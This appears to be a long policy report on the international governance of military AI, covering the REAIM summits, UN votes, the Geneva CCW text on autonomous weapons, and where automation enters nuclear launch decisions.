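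China had rejected the Seoul text mainly because of its language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The A Coruña text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but China still didn't sign it. Dropping the nuclear language did make the text easier for other nuclear powers to accept, and Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it.

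An independent commission set up by the Dutch government had proposed a binding agreement on human control of nuclear launches, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts, but RSIS found none of these in the final text. The measures REAIM did agree on are more practical than the Pentagon's list. Governments should keep audit trails, train operators before they use a system, and consider naming an official responsible for military AI. Software that recommends targets should support human judgement, not replace it. States could also exchange their methods of legal review, visit one another's facilities and set up crisis communications. But the text has no equivalent of the Pentagon's requirement that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

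There are several explanations for the drop in signatures. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the summit took place months late and lost momentum. If Afina is right, the organisers may lose signatures with each step from principles towards practice. A single summit can't show which explanation matters most, because the Americans withdrew at the same time as the text became more specific.

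### The General Assembly votes

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which includes every UN member and decides by majority vote. In 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which requested a report from the secretary-general. The United States voted for that resolution but against one in 2025 that called for three days of informal talks in Geneva.

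On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a resolution to hold a three-day meeting on military AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, though it abstained on a separate resolution about lethal autonomous weapons. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The meeting had no power to make decisions, so the delegation was presumably objecting to what might come afterwards.

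The United States stayed away from the talks in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions to kill people. They did not agree on any of these, and Russia opposed all binding measures, but most wanted to keep talking. On 30 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour, five more than a year earlier. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use.

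Far more governments support these resolutions than the REAIM texts, probably because voting to hold a discussion commits them to even less than promising to test weapons. Russia supports some UN texts on AI. In autumn 2026 another committee adopted a Russian draft on access to the technology by 79 votes to 57, but the draft excludes military uses, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

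### China's own papers

China has published its own position papers, several of them for the CCW. In a 2021 paper on military AI, it called on major powers in particular to show restraint and not to use the technology to pursue absolute military advantage. It also wanted weapons to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. This is close to the Pentagon's "governable" principle, so China accepts some of the vocabulary even though it refuses to sign the declaration.

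China's definitions are much narrower than this language suggests. In its CCW papers, China describes unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon. A truck-hunting drone with a time limit would probably not qualify, because its search ends when the time runs out.

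At the UN Security Council in September 2026, China called for restrictions and close cooperation on AI, while the United States rejected global governance, CNews reported. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. China has some reason to prefer the UN to a declaration written in Washington, since it can help draft UN texts from the start. But China's own papers provide for no more verification than the American declaration, and they leave the Chinese military just as free to decide what human control means.

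### Standards that come with the software

Whether a state has signed a set of principles matters less once its army shares software with other armies. The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation at 2.47 in the morning. Officers of an allied country built the target file over 16 hours, and that country also supplied the AI model. The software gives a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and her legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. She has to ask whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, because no published Australian doctrine covers this.

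The scene illustrates how this can happen but doesn't show how often it does. But The Cove also says that, in practice, Australian commanders deployed with partners follow whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. If the American software logs each recommendation and forces the user to open the source image, the Australians get both safeguards without negotiating for them. They may lose the image requirement just as easily if the Americans remove it in an update.

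Procurement can spread principles in a similar way. A company that wants to sell to the Pentagon has to build in the features that American tests and audits require, and it has little reason to remove them before selling to Denmark. American disputes may also affect the foreign buyer. The Cove cites Washington's break with Anthropic in February 2026 as an example of a supplier changing while the users' doctrine was still unfinished.

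It proposes local procedures as a remedy. Before a strike, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. The legal adviser would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and whether Australian rules allow the strike regardless of what the partner's tool permits. These checks may be hard to fit into 90 seconds, but they turn "appropriate judgment" into steps an army can train and a later inquiry can examine, which none of the international texts does.

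### What governments gain from shared principles

The clearest advantage of a declaration is speed, because a government that dislikes it can refuse to sign but cannot block it, as it could in the CCW. The American declaration had 45 supporters nine months after its launch. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that the CCW's members had still not committed to binding rules after 12 years of talks, although around 100 countries had backed regulation.

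Declarations also take few resources to adopt, which matters to countries with small defence ministries. A government without an AI testing office can start from an existing checklist, and the A Coruña text encourages richer states to help with training and regional centres. Common terms also make joint purchases easier. If buyer and seller both expect a drone to have been tested for a defined use, the buyer knows to ask whether the tests included snow, dusk or busy streets.

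The Australia Group has worked without legal force, but its members agreed on lists of chemicals and equipment to control, so export officials knew which shipments to stop. The AI principles have no such list. They are most likely to change behaviour where an army already wants the result, such as in testing, training and record-keeping.

### What the principles cannot do

None of the texts prohibits a weapon, so a state can observe every principle and still build the weapons that the Red Cross wants to ban. Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña document, and its reported tests of drones that select their own targets would probably be compatible with it if Ukraine had assessed the risks, trained the crews and kept people accountable. The same is true of Turkey, whose Kargu-2 drone featured in the UN report on Libya.

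Vague wording makes violations hard to identify, and without inspections nobody could check for them. Under the A Coruña text, governments share information "where consistent with national security" and explore visits "where feasible". The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but fear falling behind adversaries who accept none. A promise that nobody can check does little to solve that problem. The lack of verification matters less for testing, where each side has its own reasons to comply, than for any rule that would require an army to give up a useful weapon.

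A more serious weakness is that most of the governments that have signed these texts are not rivals preparing to fight one another, and restraint in past wars depended largely on fear of retaliation. An agreement between Canada and Denmark on careful testing does not protect either country from a badly tested Russian drone. Russia has stayed outside the main declarations, and China has endorsed only the Hague text.

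According to the US government, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement covers the two countries whose restraint matters most, but it is even less detailed than the declarations they have refused to sign.

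American policy also shows the risk of relying on one sponsor. The declaration had led to a plenary meeting and working groups before the change of administration, but Just Security reports that the process stopped in 2025. Because the work depended on American leadership, one election was enough to stop it, though supporters in 2023 could reasonably have seen that leadership as an advantage, since much of the world's AI comes from American companies.

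The Netherlands and South Korea have kept military AI on the diplomatic agenda without Washington, and their growing majority at the UN suggests that the principles can now remain in international texts without American sponsorship. It is much less certain that the principles can still influence the largest armies. In February, RSIS did not know whether anyone would host a fourth summit. The UN track may also face competition. Just Security expected that if the CCW failed to get a full mandate to negotiate a treaty, campaigners would press for one in the General Assembly, and that governments would then be unlikely to accept a second formal process on military AI as a whole.

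## The Geneva text on autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

The main talks that could lead to a treaty on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 4 September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a set of "elements" for a future agreement on what the convention calls lethal autonomous weapon systems. The United States, Russia and China accepted the text. Eleven weeks later, a conference of the CCW's members could not agree to turn the elements into a treaty.

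The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. A text that passes has the support of the major military powers, but it may pass only because it requires little of them.

### Three years of drafting

In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments could work on the wording while they disagreed about its purpose. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led 30 days of formal meetings over three years. He introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows how much the experts had provisionally agreed on nine months before the meetings ended.

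On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair, in den Bosch, circulated a new draft. Switzerland called it the minimum for moving forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil and Belgium also opposed weakening it further, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Russia wanted more changes. The United States said its main remaining concern was whether the draft stated the law accurately. On Friday afternoon the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic way of extending a deadline, and called everyone back for half past seven. That night they adopted a weaker version than Thursday's draft.

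The states that wanted a treaty were in a poor position to refuse. Without an agreed text, they would have had nothing to build on at the November conference, while a government content with existing law could accept failure. But Russia and the United States had one reason to compromise. Both want to keep the subject in the CCW, and if the talks had collapsed, it might have moved to a forum where they have no veto.

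### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons, though in den Bosch called it a "working characterisation" rather than a definition. The December version covered a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The September version uses the words "is capable of". A few hours before the adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of those words, according to a United Nations transcript. They refer to what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. He noted that the group had considered proposals based on both and had not adopted them.

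Suppose the truck-hunting drone has one mode in which a pilot marks the target and another in which software searches for it. Under the capability test, the text covers the drone whenever an army uses it, even with a pilot at the controls. If the test were primary function, the manufacturer could call the drone a piloted weapon with an emergency mode, and the rules might not apply to it. A navy can't exempt its guns by calling them defensive.

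Software updates make the test harder to apply. An update could give a piloted drone a search mode, which would bring the drone under the text without changing how it looks. The chair's statement doesn't settle whether a drone that has the camera and the computer, and lacks only the update, is already "capable" of autonomous attack.

In den Bosch did clear up a second ambiguity, the phrase "specific group of targets" in paragraph 25, which sounds like the Pentagon's "specific target group". He said this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they only give the weapon a class of targets and the software decides which objects to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. A drone that looks for "military trucks" in a box on a map is therefore covered. The case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones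 arrive remains difficult, because soldiers chose the group but software has to work out which tanks belong to it.

No delegation disputed the chair's explanation when he invited comments, and Colombia and Ireland want it to accompany the text in future talks. But the explanation is his own statement and not part of the paragraph, so a government that later finds it inconvenient could argue that it agreed only to the paragraph.

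### What the text requires

In den Bosch summarised the rest a week later at a preparatory meeting for the November conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements affirm that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies and include related prohibitions. They require control and human judgment to ensure that an attack complies with the law. They also list measures to reduce risks at different stages of a weapon's life and end with responsibility and accountability.

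The December version banned the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that nobody could use lawfully for some other reason. It also banned attacks on civilians. All of this was already illegal with any weapon. Brazil complained that the final version diluted even these prohibitions.

The control requirement is flexible, and it is new, at least in that all the major powers have now accepted it in detail. Italy noted that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", so an officer who sets the area, time limit and type of target before launch could presumably satisfy the requirement. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use, and that references to control create no new legal standard.

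The December version said that, to reduce risk, governments should make sure people can understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect. The chair had weakened this sentence slightly because nobody can guarantee that a person understands. Norway welcomed the provisions on reducing bias. The December version also asked for realistic testing, training, and measures against automation bias.

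The text confirms that states and people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The December version added that states must investigate possible violations of the law. In den Bosch later shortened one of the paragraphs on accountability to avoid interfering in countries' internal matters.

### What disappeared, and who wanted it gone

Delegations that had hoped for more listed the losses at the preparatory meeting. The table compares their statements with the December text.

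| December 2025 | September 2026 | Recorded objection or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", as delegations describe it | The United States had objected to the combined phrase in 2025 |
| Ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Absent, according to Brazil and the ICRC | No state objected to it by name in the public record |
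| States shall not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Absent | Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language; the chair thought "should" would weaken existing duties |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Absent, according to Ireland | None recorded |
| No significant change to a mission by the system without human intervention | Absent, according to Norway and France | Türkiye insisted on freedom to navigate and self-protect within an authorised mission |
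| Legal review after significant modifications | Absent, according to Ireland | The United States said the group needed more time |

Ireland, Brazil, Norway and Cuba also regretted the loss of requirements that the weapons be reliable and predictable and that investigators be able to trace what happened. Brazil said that all the previous drafts had contained these ideas, but the words do not occur in the December version. Ireland more accurately traced the lost language to the draft of 5 June 2026. Armenia welcomed the reference to reliability on 3 September, so it must have been removed in the last day and a half. In den Bosch had said that some delegations did not regard certain words in the paragraph on understanding a weapon's effects as agreed legal terms, and he probably meant the ones that were removed.

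It is harder to establish who removed what, because the delegations did much of the final drafting in informal sessions. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental last-minute changes but did not name them. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news outlet, reported in late September that American and Russian diplomats had spent about 15 hours editing the text and had removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The public transcripts don't confirm this. The December version asked only for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. That is looser than checking every target, so RBC-Ukraine may have overstated what was removed, unless a later draft was stricter.

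American influence is clearest in the control standard. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records that the United States called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term that IHL does not require. The United States did not want to combine judgment and control in one standard because states understand them differently. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that Washington also opposed "meaningful human control". After the adoption, the American delegate praised the final text for explaining how judgment and control relate.

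The objection is more than obstruction, because Britain reads the phrase as meaning limits before launch and Austria reads it as meaning control throughout the attack, so both could sign the same treaty and apply it differently. But the United States wanted to spell out concrete measures instead, and several of those have disappeared from the text.

### A ship's gun, a searching drone and a weapon against people

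A ship's automatic gun can shoot down an incoming missile while a sailor only watches, so paragraph 25 covers it. This has few consequences because the target is plainly military, there are rarely civilians between the ship and the missile, and the sailor can switch the gun off. She makes her main judgment earlier, when she decides whether to turn on the automatic mode near a busy air route. Governments could still exempt such guns from a future treaty. The December text explicitly allowed certain types of system to be excluded, and Türkiye pointed out that the final characterisation does not prejudge future understandings.

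The text matters more for the drone that searches for trucks. Under the December version, the officer could not have used it unless he could anticipate and limit its effects in that place at that time. An attack on a market road at noon would probably have failed this test. Without that rule, the attack may be just as illegal under the general ban on indiscriminate attacks, but a prosecutor or military lawyer would have to build the argument from older rules. The December version would also have required a person to intervene before any significant change to the mission, which covered a drone that finds no truck in its box and extends the search by itself. The September version leaves that question to later talks.

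The legal scholar Sari (2026) raises a problem for the officer under either version. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and picking out the actual person or object. The duty applies to whatever the weapon finally attacks, so nobody can complete it at launch, when the target is still unknown. If this is right, either the software must do part of the check or a person must stay involved. Sari does not conclude that every search by a drone is illegal, and examines how people and machines divide the work. But the argument counts against the idea that a careful officer can do all the legal work in advance.

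The December text did not ban drones that hunt soldiers instead of trucks, but it recommended that states restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would have ruled out attacks on people, although "military objects" may have been loose drafting for "military objectives", which include fighters. Under the September text, an army may use such a drone if it judges, with no check by an outside body, that the drone can tell a soldier from a farmer, and a fighting soldier from one who is surrendering or wounded.

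### Two tiers, in several versions

Diplomats call a combination of bans and restrictions the two-tier approach. Nearly everyone in Geneva now supports it, partly because the term can mean very different things. Spain and France praised the September text for having two tiers, while Cuba regretted that the text no longer had them.

| Version | First tier: banned | Second tier: restricted |
|---|---|---|
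| GGE text | Weapons that existing law already forbids | All others, through control, judgment and risk reduction |
| Germany | Fully autonomous weapons completely outside human control | Weapons with autonomous functions |
| ICRC | Weapons that target people, and unpredictable weapons | All others, by target, area, time and number of strikes |

The German first tier resembles China's narrow definition of unacceptable weapons, and few armies want the weapons it bans. Only the ICRC's version would ban weapons that some armies want. In a working paper for the last GGE session, the ICRC (2026) repeated its call for a ban on targeting people and also proposed that autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature". They could then attack a tank, which is a military objective wherever it is, but not a farmhouse, which becomes a lawful target only if soldiers use it, for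 example by firing from its windows.

This second limit sensibly divides the work between people and software. Engineers can train a program to recognize the shape of a tank, but a farmhouse looks much the same with or without a machine-gunner inside, and someone has to understand the situation to tell the difference. The limit would have a military drawback. Many armed groups drive ordinary pickups, which are military targets only because of how they are used, so the limit would bar autonomous drones from hunting them.

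The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the September text was a "missed opportunity" because it restates general rules without turning them into guidance for the people who develop and use these weapons. It still considered the text enough to start treaty negotiations. Those negotiations could include the bans it wants, whereas insisting on the bans first would have given opponents another reason to delay.

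### The November conference

Just over half of the 128 CCW parties supported a treaty when the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. In August, the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the GGE's text, including 66 CCW parties. The number had grown quickly. In September 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) had reported a joint statement by 42 states. A year later, Brazil spoke for 47, and Algeria made a similar statement for the African members.

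Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch treaty negotiations. They wanted governments to agree on the treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of reporting by The Guardian. heise online's *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the United States asked for a five-year mandate. In September the American delegation had said it wanted more time because it thought the experts should meet more often, divide into legal and technical subgroups, and exchange information about how their armies apply the law to these weapons. These suggestions are useful, especially the subgroups, but none requires a five-year delay.

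Russia objected to procedure as well as to substance. At the September meeting it argued that the conference should discuss new topics only if a state had officially introduced them and everyone had already agreed to discuss them. On those grounds it opposed work on gender and on explosive weapons in towns. In November, unnamed diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians were deliberately dragging out the talks and not acting in good faith. The German news site heise online writes that Russia used the consensus rule to bring the conference's regular work almost to a standstill, including the five-yearly review of the CCW's existing protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Delay is an effective tactic at a six-day meeting because time spent on the agenda leaves less for the mandate. Egypt also protested loudly on the last day because several states that have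 not joined the convention had been kept out of the negotiations.

On Saturday 21 November the conference extended the experts' talks by two years. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, says the experts are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Thöni, said governments would decide then whether the result should be binding.

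"Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate", which would have committed the states to bargaining over a final agreement. It is still a small advance on the old mandate, because the experts must now work on the instrument itself instead of its elements. The two-year limit also matters, because the American proposal would have let governments put off difficult choices until 2031. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but admitted that people could take a more pessimistic view. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

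The CCW last banned a weapon in 1995, when it prohibited blinding lasers. In 2003 it adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, which mainly obliges states to clear unexploded munitions after the fighting. Norway cited that protocol as a model for the next talks, but the Guardian overlooks it in reporting that the CCW has not adopted a new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

### What governments said for themselves

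News reports attributed the result to different countries. The RBC-Ukraine article lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a binding treaty and supporters of a voluntary agreement, and lists China among those open to a new protocol. The governments' own statements, mostly from the September meeting, are more varied.

| State | Position in its own statements |
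|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand | Negotiate now; Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand specified a binding instrument |
| Norway, Switzerland | Aim for binding rules, possibly combined with voluntary ones |
| Germany | Ready to negotiate a binding protocol that can win consensus; would also accept another mandate |
| France | The mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but France would accept what all can support |
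| Britain | A new CCW mandate with broad support; nothing on whether rules should bind |
| Japan | "Universal and effective norms" that can command consensus |
| South Korea | Continue in the GGE with all major states; nothing on legal form |
| Türkiye | The work should not be a step towards a binding instrument |
| China | Supports developing rules under the CCW and a mutually acceptable mandate |
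| India | More time to deliberate and exchange national practice |
| Israel | Continue the discussion under a future mandate |
| United States | More time, more sessions and specialist subgroups |
| Russia | Continue the discussion; no convincing case for new limits |

Türkiye belongs on the list of opponents, but Germany does not, since its foreign ministry told heise online that it was prepared to join negotiations on a binding protocol. France is also more open than the list suggests. Britain, Japan and South Korea avoided the question in September, though The Guardian's reporters may have heard them speak more plainly in November. China's support is hard to assess. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* notes that Beijing has consistently demanded meaningful human control, but a protocol based on China's narrow definition would cover very few weapons.

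The consensus rule makes it easy for governments to stay vague about whether they want a treaty. A government that would rather not have one can praise the process and let Russia object, without having to explain itself to voters or allies. One European diplomat quoted by The Guardian thought there had been no real political will to regulate these weapons, or at least not enough given the urgency of the problem. If so, Russia blocked a mandate that some of its critics did not much want either. Only a vote, or a negotiation that Russia could not block, would show which states those are.

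### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, and those on autonomous weapons have passed by large majorities. The first, in December 2023, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it. In December 2024 the Assembly approved informal talks in New York by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and Russia again voted no.

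The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution was more specific, calling on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour when the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the draft. This does not necessarily mean that support fell after 2024, because turnout often differs between the committee and the full Assembly. The total for 2026 is unconfirmed.

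These majorities overstate support for a treaty. None of the three resolutions committed states to anything beyond more talks, so a state could vote for all of them and still prefer a voluntary code. The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate, about 70, is a better measure of support, though some of them might not ratify the resulting treaty.

### A treaty without the CCW

Supporters of binding rules could leave the Geneva talks and write their own treaty, as other governments did with landmines and cluster munitions. They might start in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or at a conference of willing states. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out after the November meeting that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

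Such a treaty could be much stronger if its drafters restored the language on predictability, added the ICRC's ban on targeting people and included the duty not to make or transfer forbidden weapons. It could also apply outside armed conflict. heise online reports that campaigners have criticised the Geneva talks for paying too little attention to the spread of these weapons and their use by governments against their own people. A new forum could also address software that selects targets for humans to approve, such as the Israeli systems used in Gaza, which the GGE's text does not cover.

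The main problem is that several states would probably stay out. Russia, the United States and Israel reject binding rules in principle, according to heise online, and Türkiye and India would probably not join either. This gives weight to Singapore's warning that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons. Even South Africa, which wants treaty negotiations, cautioned against moving them out of the CCW, because separate forums could deepen the divisions between states. The Geneva talks might also produce a weaker result if the strongest supporters focused on another forum.

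A treaty can influence countries that never join, but this would be harder with autonomous weapons than it was with mines. Anyone can photograph a mine in a field and embarrass the army that laid it. A drone strike leaves no such proof that software chose the victim, so an army outside the treaty could deny it. The pressure would work better on companies and allies. Members could refuse to buy banned weapons or export parts for them, and a NATO country that had joined would have to decide how far it could help American forces that used them.

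These considerations favour a narrow treaty over a broad one. A general agreement on control and judgment benefits most from including the major powers, since it depends on shared habits of testing and review, and the CCW has already produced wording they accept. A ban on weapons that target people gains less from waiting, because the powers that reject it now are unlikely to accept it by consensus in 2028. The smaller group of states that wants the ban could adopt it among themselves, but they would have to accept that it might protect nobody in the wars where armies are most likely to use such weapons.

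Article 8 of the CCW may offer a route in between. Panama pointed to it after finding it among the options in a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. The article lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol, and the 66 parties that say they are ready to negotiate would be barely enough. The conference would keep the talks inside the convention and force every government to take a position on a draft. States could probably still veto the protocol, because the article requires them to adopt it in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus.

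Supporters can wait until the experts finish before choosing between these routes. The ICRC's delegate told the September meeting that the old mandate was over. The new one also has a deadline. Preparing a draft treaty outside the CCW in the meantime would have little downside. It would also give Russia and the United States, which both want to keep the subject in Geneva, a reason to offer more than another extension.

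## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where automation enters it

The software behind a nuclear launch decision is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures that detect an attack and transmit a launch order. The Geneva text on autonomous weapons would not cover most of this software, because a warning system does not attack anything.

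The American launch process is the best documented. It gives the president the option of launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons when sensors report incoming missiles, before any explosion. The option exists because silos cannot move and an attack might cut the president's links to the forces; the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes both as acutely vulnerable. The Pentagon prefers the term "launch under attack" and says it would rely on several independent sensors. That term is misleading because the American missiles would leave before the incoming warheads exploded, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

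### From the first detection to the launch

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out the steps of a U.S. launch decision during a Russian attack with land-based missiles. The table follows his account. Its last two columns show the time left after each step if missiles take 30 minutes to arrive from Russia, or 15 minutes from a submarine closer to the American coast. The columns assume that officers work at the same pace in both cases, although they would presumably hurry or skip steps in a submarine attack.

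| Minutes after launch | Step | Minutes left, land-based missile | Minutes left, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust | 29 | 14 |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | 26 | 11 |
| 4–9 | Officers alert the president and connect advisers | 21 | 6 |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the options | 20 | 5 |
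| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and computers update the likely targets | 15 | 0 |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | 13 | Too late |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and proves his identity | 12.5 | Too late |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the order to the crews | 10 | Too late |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles | 8 | Too late |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | 3 | Too late |

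US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) runs the American nuclear forces. A military aide stays close to the president with a satchel, the "football", which reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president identifies himself with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". During the conference on a possible launch, the defence secretary and the generals give their views only if he asks for them. According to the Congressional Research Service, he does not need their consent to order a launch, and neither they nor Congress can overrule him.

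The launch order is about half the length of a tweet. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes to unlock the weapons and codes that prove the order is genuine. The crews compare the proof codes with codes they already hold. This check protects against a forged order but not a mistaken one. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM accidentally retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

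Blair estimates that the president would have seven minutes to decide whether to launch, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles.

A submarine attack would leave the president almost no time to decide. In Blair's timeline, the last missile leaves its silo ten minutes after the president's decision. If warheads landed after 15 minutes, launching all the missiles in time would require a decision by the fifth minute, when officers might still be trying to reach the president.

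But the president could wait for explosions and still retaliate, because American submarines at sea would probably survive. In Blair's scenario, those submarines start firing only 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed. By waiting, the president would risk losing the silos, and perhaps his life or his link to the submarines.

### Russia, China and shorter distances

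Outside analysts say Russia also has a launch-on-warning posture, and it has its own early-warning satellites and radars. Its president, defence minister and chief of the general staff reportedly each have a nuclear briefcase. Russia also has a backup system for retaliating if its leaders are dead.

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later. The United States claims that China may now be moving to launch on warning, and cites China's new missile silos as evidence. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, who wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. China is also thought to be building a network of satellites and several kinds of radar, but Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and these efforts.

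Neighbouring nuclear states have even less time. After India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. That is too short to consult a head of government, so Pakistan has a strong incentive to automate at least the assessment.

### Software in the chain today, and plans for AI

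| Part of the chain | What software already does | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Helps detect and track launches, and predicts where missiles will land | Spots signs of an attack earlier than analysts can |
| Data fusion | Combines data from ground and space sensors | Adds intelligence reports and unconventional sensors |
| Planning | Loads targets from a war plan into missiles | Models missions and compares options during a crisis |
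| Communications | Carries warnings and coded orders | Sends analysis and recommendations to leaders faster |

Much of nuclear early warning has been partly automated for decades. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing American systems as semi-automated and expects AI to improve how they process, verify and present information.

STRATCOM wants to make more use of AI. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, said in August 2026 that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst spots them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wants tools that quickly model missions for leaders. He acknowledged that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, and said that AI would not replace people in key decisions. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, was also enthusiastic about AI and committed to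 keeping decisions in human hands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025).

Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that Correll warned in the same speech that controlling information may become as consequential as controlling territory. This applies to his own plans too, because a warning system that draws on more sources gives an enemy more places to plant false data.

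It is hard to tell how much AI the nuclear powers already use in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The SIPRI Yearbook for 2026 says AI is currently used for support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, according to a summary in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026). Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told The New York Times that no country has handed the launch button to AI, but that AI systems now shape all the information behind a launch decision, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The claim that AI shapes all of this information goes well beyond SIPRI's finding, and no public evidence supports it. There is less dispute that AI's role is growing. SIPRI's Lora Saalman wrote in February that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems,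 according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

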